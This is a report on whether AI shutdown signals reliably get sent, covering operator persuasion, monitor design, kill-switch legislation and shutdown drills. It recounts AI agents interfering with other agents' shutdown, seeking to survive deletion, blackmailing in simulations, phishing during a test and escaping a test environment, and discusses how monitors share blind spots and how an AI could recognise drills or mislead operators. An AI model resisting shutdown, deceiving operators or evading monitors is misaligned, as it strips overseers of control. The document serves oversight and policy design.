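An AI causes a missed stop through influence only if it makes an attempt and the attempt works:

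P(missed stop through influence) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The robot and persuasion experiments estimate only the second factor, because people told the machines to make the attempt, while Anthropic's simulations estimate only the first. Multiplying the published figures would be meaningless because they concern different kinds of influence and different people. None of the three tested a trained operator with a real shutdown control.

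### Agents that interfere with another agent's shutdown

People can't read everything that hundreds of agents write, so developers use AI monitors to watch the agents and may let a monitor or another agent pass on the stop signal. The assumption about the stop signal then also has to hold when an AI sends it.

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, September 2026) tests whether AI agents interfere with another agent's shutdown. Across the 17 models tested, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents and 8.4% of control runs, according to Financial Express, an Indian newspaper.

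According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers only asked the agents to explore their environment, so an unfinished task could not explain the result. This improves on the maths tests by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models may have resisted shutdown simply to finish the problems.

Interference became more common when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents took part. An explicit ban reduced it but did not eliminate it. It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, and much less common when the environment presented shutdown as routine. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped interference almost completely, but it rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

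That last result matters most for monitors. It suggests that an agent busy with invoices would rarely interfere with another agent's shutdown. But a monitor's job is to trigger shutdowns, so its ordinary work may not prevent interference as well. The effect of group size is also a concern, because adding monitors for safety makes the group larger, at least if the monitors can communicate with each other and with the agents they watch.

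In the invented example from the first section, staff decided to stop the system in 85,500 of 100,000 dangerous cases. If an AI relay blocked 38.3% of those signals, the system would stop in about 52% of all dangerous cases instead of 85%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the 38.3% rate is an average over 17 models in an artificial setting, and agents that attempt sabotage might fail against a mechanism they can't reach.

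Some coverage makes the behaviour sound more like self-preservation than it was. The headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's interview with Hagendorff, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), describes agents that sabotage "their own" shutdown and speak of murder, but the 38.3% figure concerns interference on behalf of another agent. The newspaper also describes the agents' language as emotional, and a human operator who reads such messages in a log may respond to them much as some students responded to the robot.

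### Agents that fight each other

Other work shows that agents do not always protect their peers. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which several agents shared a computer system. Each was told to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. Within four hours of noticing each other, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and had begun to fight, and they ended up killing each other's processes.

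A simulation by the startup Emergence gave mixed results. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

These reports don't contradict the findings of Knecht and colleagues, whose agents had no competing tasks. Together they suggest that an AI monitor's relationship with the agent it watches may affect whether it sends the stop signal. A monitor on the same team may protect the agent and cause a missed stop, while one with a conflicting task may cause a false stop. A monitor that believes other agents too readily could cause either error.

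Testing each agent alone would not rule this out. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the off-switch game to several agents and shows that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

### Three monitors with a shared blind spot

The usual answer to an unreliable monitor is to add more monitors. The following figures are invented. Three monitors each miss 10% of dangers, and any one of them can stop the system. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same danger with probability

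0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that a shared cause blinds all three in 5% of dangerous cases. They might run on the same model, or the agent might have falsified the records that all of them read. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, so in the other 95% of cases it must miss a share q for which 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10. This gives q ≈ 0.053, and the chance that all three miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

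or about 5%, which is 50 times as high as before. More monitors hardly help:

| Number of monitors | All miss, independent errors | All miss, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

Making the shared cause of misses less frequent helps. If it makes all three monitors miss in only 1% of cases, and each monitor still misses 10% of cases overall, all three miss the same case about 1.1% of the time.

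A developer can look for such a cause by counting how often monitors miss the same planted danger. In 1,000 trials, two independent monitors would both miss about 10, while the two in the example would both miss about 53. The count would reveal a weakness that the planted dangers trigger, but not one that appears only when a capable agent tries to influence the monitors.

The shared cause also affects how many monitors should have to agree. Suppose each one raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless runs, independently of the others. If any of the three can stop the system, 10,000 harmless runs lead to about 297 false stops. If two must agree, there are only about 3. Requiring two to agree raises the share of missed dangers from 0.1% to 2.8% if the monitors' errors are independent, but only from 5.0% to about 5.8% with the shared cause. A developer who wrongly believes that the monitors are independent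 may therefore accept hundreds of false stops for very little extra protection.

### Separate model families

The most direct way to reduce a shared cause is to use monitors from different developers, preferably outside the model family of the agent they watch. The investigators at OpenAI had this problem because their transcript-reading agents shared a model with some of the attackers. The lower interference rate for unfamiliar agents in Knecht and colleagues' experiment also supports using monitors from outside the group.

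But models from different developers may fail in the same way. The 16 models Anthropic tested came from several companies, and essentially all would attempt misconduct. Using several families also means paying for several services, testing each new version of each model, and perhaps accepting a weaker monitor because the best one belongs to the agent's family. A developer may also hesitate to show confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. The developer can use the planted-danger count to judge whether the extra family is worth these drawbacks.

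### Fixed stopping rules

A fixed rule leaves the sender nothing to decide. For example, a developer might stop any agent that contacts an address outside an approved list, whatever explanation the agent gives. Ordinary code can apply such a rule, and engineers can then prove

□ ( trigger ⇒ ◇≤T sent )

where "trigger" is true when the listed event occurs. This brings the decision link inside the proof. Nobody can argue with the code, frighten it or make it feel sorry for the agent.

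It remains unproved that danger will trigger the stop signal. An agent that knows the list of approved addresses could do harm through one of them. The rule will also stop agents that have good reasons for breaking it. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous runs and also stops 2% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 runs, 10 of them dangerous, it would stop 9 or 10 dangerous runs and about 200 harmless ones. After a few weeks, staff would probably ask for exceptions, and each exception would make persuasion possible again.

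A sensible compromise is to stop the agent first and hear its reasons afterwards. Its argument then affects only whether it restarts, and the staff have time to check its claims while nothing is running. Where an abrupt stop would do damage, as in the database example, the rule can include a fixed cleanup period that the agent can't extend by argument.

Reversible stops might also meet less resistance from other agents, since they interfered more when the shutdown seemed more permanent. Saving the agent's state and treating the stop as routine would take little effort. But making a stop easy to reverse also makes it easier to reverse too soon, as OpenAI did on 7 July, so the restart should still need separate approval.

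If operators must hear an agent before they decide, limiting its messages, for example to a single one of 50 words, would help by removing the advantage of volume. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, an AI with similar limits on each message was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so a limit can't replace a rule.

A warning may also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The wording probably matters, because research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. A console might therefore display a notice that the agent is arguing for its own continued operation. But the warning may weaken good reasons as well as bad ones. In the disclosure study, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed the researchers'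 threshold for accuracy.

### Several people who can each stop the system

A developer can also let any one of several people stop the system. To prevent a stop, an AI must then influence all of them. If three people each had the 30% chance of giving in that Horstmann and colleagues measured, and they decided independently, all three would give in about 3% of the time. Blackmail also becomes harder, because the AI needs something to use against each person.

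The calculation with three monitors also applies to people. Three operators who read the same persuasive message in the same chat room, or who answer to the same manager, are not independent. They should see the evidence separately, and at least one should have no direct contact with the AI. Each operator may also leave the decision to the others. A rota that makes one person responsible for each alert reduces that risk and still lets the others send the signal.

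Letting any one of three people stop the system again leads to more false stops. If each person wrongly stops it once a year, the three together will do so about three times a year, and an attacker needs to fool only one of them to halt it. A developer can limit the damage by requiring two people to approve a restart, but this also makes each false stop last longer.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

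A sceptic can argue that these experiments greatly exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's researchers gave their models reason to think that ethical options would fail, which made crime the obvious next step in the story. Models trained on a lot of fiction about rebellious machines may be acting out that role. Knecht and colleagues gave their agents nothing to do except look around, and the behaviour disappeared almost entirely when the agents were given an ordinary task. Financial Express rightly cautions that the study does not show that current systems would resist a real shutdown. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had every opportunity to manipulate OpenAI's staff but mostly ignored them.

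This is a persuasive reason not to expect agents in normal use to interfere in 38.3% of shutdowns or to blackmail their managers regularly. But there are several reasons not to dismiss the risk.

Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nächster Alarm* (2026) reports that an AI working on a test task tried to manipulate people with phishing emails, which the researchers had not planned. The AI was trying to solve the task, not to avoid shutdown, but an agent willing to deceive strangers for a test result might also deceive an operator who was about to end the test.

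The persuasion experiments are also less open to the criticism that they are contrived, because they involved real people and, in one case, real money. They show that the second factor in the formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds, may be substantial. Even a very low rate of attempts can matter at scale. If one run in 10,000 included a serious attempt to mislead an operator, a developer with a million runs would face 100 attempts.

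Low rates in realistic tests are only limited reassurance. *ShutdownMod* tested only goals that the agents received in their instructions, and acknowledges that agents that acquired harmful goals in training may resist more. Operators most need a working stop signal for those agents.

Even if the sceptic is right about nearly all present systems, that does not show that a proof can safely leave out the assumption. Anyone who claims that a danger will lead to a stop has to justify that claim for the rare agent that does try to influence the sender.

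A better experiment would let the agent influence whether and when someone sends a shutdown request, as *ShutdownMod* recommends for future tests. Researchers could put trained operators in charge of a real stop control and compare their decisions when the agent can and can't talk to them. They would need about 430 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% in the share of needed stops that operators make. That is far fewer than the 18,978 conversations in the persuasion study, although trained operators would be much harder to recruit than online volunteers.

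## Kill-switch laws and shutdown drills: who may send the signal and how it is tested

An operator may notice a danger, have a working control within reach and resist every argument from the AI, but still leave the system running. They may lack the authority to stop it, feel no duty to, or fear blame for a false alarm. Operator availability therefore depends not only on attention but also on authority and incentives, which come from employers and the law.

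People who are allowed to stop a machine may still not do it. Anyone may press the marked stop button on an escalator. But Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man who was trapped at the bottom of an escalator. More than twenty minutes went by before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

Companies also have to weigh what a stop costs them. If a needless stop costs c and a missed one costs h, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds c/(c + h). Suppose a needless stop would cost a developer $2 million, and leaving a dangerous system running would do $500 million of harm. For society as a whole, the threshold is 2/502, or about 0.4%. If the developer expected to pay for only $10 million of the harm, its own threshold would be 2/12, or about 17%. At a 5% chance of danger,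 the developer would save money by continuing, although stopping would be better for society. This is a good argument for giving someone outside the company a say in when to stop the system.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez, a law professor, looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules set in advance and decided the hard cases personally. Removing 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

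In 972 of these, about 80%, no stop occurred, meaning that the system kept running or the harm continued to completion. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers made the other 209.

The 80% includes many cases in which someone could have stopped the system. Perez classified feasibility separately, counting a stop as available if some actor could have activated it by pressing a switch or invoking a legal power.

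| Feasibility of a stop | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Available, and someone used it | 238 |
| Available, but nobody used it | 342 |
| Possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 507 |
| Possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |
| Impossible even in principle | 0 |

The 238 follows from the other published counts. No stop was available in 633 incidents (52%). In another 28%, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. Where a stop was available, someone used it in only 41% of cases.

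Many of the 342 stops labelled "available" may not have been usable in practice, because the definition doesn't require the actor to have known about the danger or had time to act. A regulator with an unused power might count even if nobody had told it about the incident.

Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps with little human supervision. Of the 82 agentic incidents in which nobody stopped the system, 47 (57%) had an available stop that nobody used, compared with 26% for non-agentic systems. Of the other 35 agentic incidents, 30 lacked the technology for a stop and 5 lacked the legal authority. A law that gave someone the authority to stop agents, without ensuring that the means existed and that people used them, would have addressed very few of these cases.

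All these figures are rough. The two models initially agreed on feasibility in only about 60% of incidents. Perez re-examined 24 difficult or serious incidents on which they had agreed and changed the result in five. One rule classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which greatly affects the legal total. The biggest problem is that the incidents come from a database of harms, which is less likely to include dangers that staff stopped quietly, so the 41% does not estimate how often operators act in time.

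### What the legal texts require

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks for governing AI, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from processing requests, cut off its users and shut it down. A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that such an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The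 company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order, and the department would then check.

The Secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident has happened. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, pursuit of an unintended goal, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce Secretary act earlier. The Secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

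The definition of a covered incident also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it may not cover the incident that prompted it. In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

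The bill doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown. It also excuses a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its switch may discover a defect only in an emergency.

Under Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, as he described it, anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the developer would be responsible for activating it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected and blocked it. Leaving activation to the developer involves fewer steps than a government order, but the company deciding whether to use the switch would still bear the losses from a needless stop.

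California does not yet require a kill switch. Governor Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the new order's proposals, including a switch whose efficacy an independent organisation verifies on an ongoing basis. If "efficacy" covers only the mechanism, an inspector could confirm that the switch cuts off a model in four seconds without checking who is on duty at night or whether that person is authorised to use it. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch”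 framework* reports that Newsom has acknowledged the term kill switch "means a lot of things".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, already enacted, requires high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". The provider builds the control, and the overseer works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the Act recognises that overseers need permission to use the stop. But Perez notes that no public authority can invoke it, and that the requirement does not define a safe state or specify who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

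| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's order | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects | Mainly the company, which must report | Presumably the developer | Undecided | The deployer's overseer |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer | Undecided | The overseer |
| Who sends the stop signal | The company | The developer | Undecided | The overseer |
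| Deadline | 15 days to report, then "as soon as practicable" after an order | None reported | Undecided | None |
| What someone checks | Compliance, after an order | None reported | The switch, on an ongoing basis | The design, before sale |

Checking the sender's readiness with a drill is not a stated requirement in any column, although California's experts could add one.

### Links added by a government order

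Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have no button of their own. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no direct access to a developer's servers. Its order would be a message to the company, whose staff would then send the stop signal. For this route to work, the following must hold:

detection + report + determination + order + company's response + δ < H

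The bill allows 15 days, or 360 hours, for the report alone, while in the July incident the time until the harm, H, was about 76.5 hours.

Officials can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it couldn't carry out the order as written and withdrew both models from everyone.

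A company can still stop its own system without an order, so a government order is a second way to stop it. In the first section's invented example, staff failed to notice 10,000 of 100,000 dangerous cases, and noticed another 4,500 but did not act. A government that relies on the company's reports can help only in those 4,500 cases. If orders arrived in time in a third of them, the system would stop in about 86% of dangerous cases instead of about 85%. The gain would be larger for a company with strong reasons not to stop.

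Other sources of detection would probably help more. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and a quick way for victims to alert developers and officials might have led to an earlier stop. California's experts are also considering independent verifiers inside AI laboratories, who could report a danger the company preferred to ignore if they can see the monitoring data.

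Legal definitions can slow the decision too. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* warns that thresholds tied to legal instruments may be impractical to apply under time pressure. It gives the example of deciding whether an event infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Officials in Washington might have similar trouble deciding whether an AI had pursued a goal that its developer never intended.

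### What a shutdown drill tests

Engineers can test a mechanism by sending it a stop signal and timing the halt. A shutdown drill starts earlier, with a simulated danger, and tests the people as well. The organiser might run a harmless agent that contacts a forbidden address, without warning the staff on duty, and record when:

1. the monitor raises an alert
2. someone reads it
3. someone decides to stop the system
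4. the signal reaches the mechanism
5. the system halts, according to equipment it cannot alter

The times show which link is slow. The drill should also cover the restart, because OpenAI's quick response on 5 July achieved little once the evaluations resumed two days later.

An organiser can test whether staff will act without a manager's permission by holding the drill on a night when senior managers are unreachable and the affected run is the company's most expensive. If the person on duty recognises the danger but waits until morning for permission, the drill has exposed a failure that no test of the mechanism could reveal. If the plan includes a government order, officials also need to take part. They would receive a practice report, make the determination and send an order that the company can authenticate.

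A tabletop walkthrough is a cheaper exercise in which people talk through an incident without touching the system. It can reveal an unclear threshold or an outdated telephone number, but it can't show that the stop signal reaches the system.

### Failure rates after 300 successful drills

Suppose an organisation holds 300 drills and the system stops in time in every one. If each drill fails independently with probability p, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is

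p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer when that number is large.

| Drills without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 (monthly for a year) | 22% |
| 52 (weekly for a year) | 5.6% |
| 300 (weekly for nearly six years) | 1.0% |
| 3,000 (weekly for about 58 years) | 0.1% |

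Staff, software and AI models will all change during six years of weekly drills, so the early results may be poor evidence about the current system. People also can't rehearse as often as engineers can test software. Khan compared SoundGate's code with its model over 12 million operations, and no organisation could hold that many drills. The evidence about the human steps will therefore be much weaker than the evidence about the mechanism.

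The 1% limit also applies to real emergencies only if they resemble the drills. When the organiser announces a drill, staff are already watching the console and know they are supposed to press the button. The drill therefore barely tests whether they would notice an emergency and decide to act, which are the steps that most need testing.

The timing of drills matters for a similar reason. Suppose every drill is held with rested staff during a 40-hour working week. If emergencies are equally likely at any hour, about 76% of them will happen outside those hours. If the failure rate is 1% during working hours and 20% at other times, the overall rate is about 15%, but 300 successful drills during working hours would not reveal it.

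An AI that recognises drills can make them even less informative. Suppose it recognises 90% of drills and cooperates in those, but in unrecognised drills and real emergencies it successfully resists shutdown with probability p. Each drill then fails with probability 0.1p, so 300 successful drills show only that p is below about 10%. If the AI recognises every drill, the results provide no evidence of how it would behave in an emergency. Recognition matters less when the mechanism doesn't need the AI's cooperation, but the AI could still hide evidence from the monitor or mislead the operator.

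Unannounced drills at random hours give better evidence, but they can lead staff to assume that alerts are drills. If staff face 50 drills a year and one real emergency every two years, that assumption will be right 99% of the time. Staff therefore need to respond to every alert as if it were real, and only the organiser should be able to call off a drill. Frequent drills may also make stops seem routine to the agents. In the experiment by Knecht and colleagues, making stops seem routine reduced interference.

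### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

A group of agents needs a stand-down drill, in which the operator orders every agent to stop and the organiser then looks for anything still running. The organiser needs a separate inventory of running processes, accounts and scheduled tasks, because counting acknowledgements would miss any agent that was not on the operator's list and so never received the order. The organiser should also check whether a surviving agent restarts the others or uses files they left behind, as agents at OpenAI did in July.

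Large groups are hard to stop completely. If each of 1,200 agents stops with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%, so at least one agent continues in about 70% of stand-downs. An outside control that cuts the whole group off from the network would avoid this problem for actions that need the network.

If all 1,200 agents stop in one drill, that counts as one success, not 1,200, because a single fault could affect the entire group. The organiser should also send a forged stand-down order, which no agent should obey. Otherwise, a group that stops on anyone's order would get a perfect score.

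### Objections to mandated kill switches

Critics of these laws worry about false stops in services that people depend on. Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. Perez describes how firefighters in Quebec, following railway instructions, shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train in 2013. With no locomotive running, the air brakes gradually lost pressure. The train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

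The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this objection. When writing the rules, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving a service to a backup or an earlier version. These provisions are sensible, but a backup that has never carried a full load may also fail, so drills should include switching to it.

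Attackers might also misuse a switch. The bill doesn't specify how a company should check that an emergency order is genuine, and a convincing forgery could shut down a service that thousands of businesses use. Requiring the company's staff to carry out the order gives them a chance to notice a forgery but adds some delay. Digital signatures would be a more reliable safeguard.

Officials could abuse the power too. In the June case, the government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic did not restore full access until 1 July. The bill would require the Secretary to report each order to Congress, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to court within 60 days. These checks are fairly weak, because a request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order and fails automatically if the department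 doesn't answer within five days. But the June directive is also an argument for a statute, since the government acted without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

A more technical objection is that stopping a model may not stop the agent that uses it. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that the software around a model can switch to another company's model if the connection fails. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considers a local stop much easier, since it may only require cutting the power or blocking internet access. Both views are plausible because Vermeer is describing a single building or data centre, while Nguyen is describing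 an agent that could be anywhere. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an agentic system at every site where someone can halt it, along with emergency powers over infrastructure. These measures would help with Nguyen's case, although an agent that used a foreign model could remain out of reach.

Finally, kill switches may distract lawmakers and companies from limiting what agents are allowed to do. Such limits would probably have been better protection than a kill switch in July. Supporters can reply that permissions also fail, and that a duty to build a stop would fill a gap, since the technology for one was missing in 30 of the 82 unstopped agentic incidents in Perez's data.

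Drills can help companies decide what permissions to give an agent. If realistic drills show that staff need 25 minutes to stop the agent, it shouldn't have permissions that let it do intolerable harm within 25 minutes. For example, a company that can afford to lose $50,000 could limit the agent's payments to $2,000 a minute.
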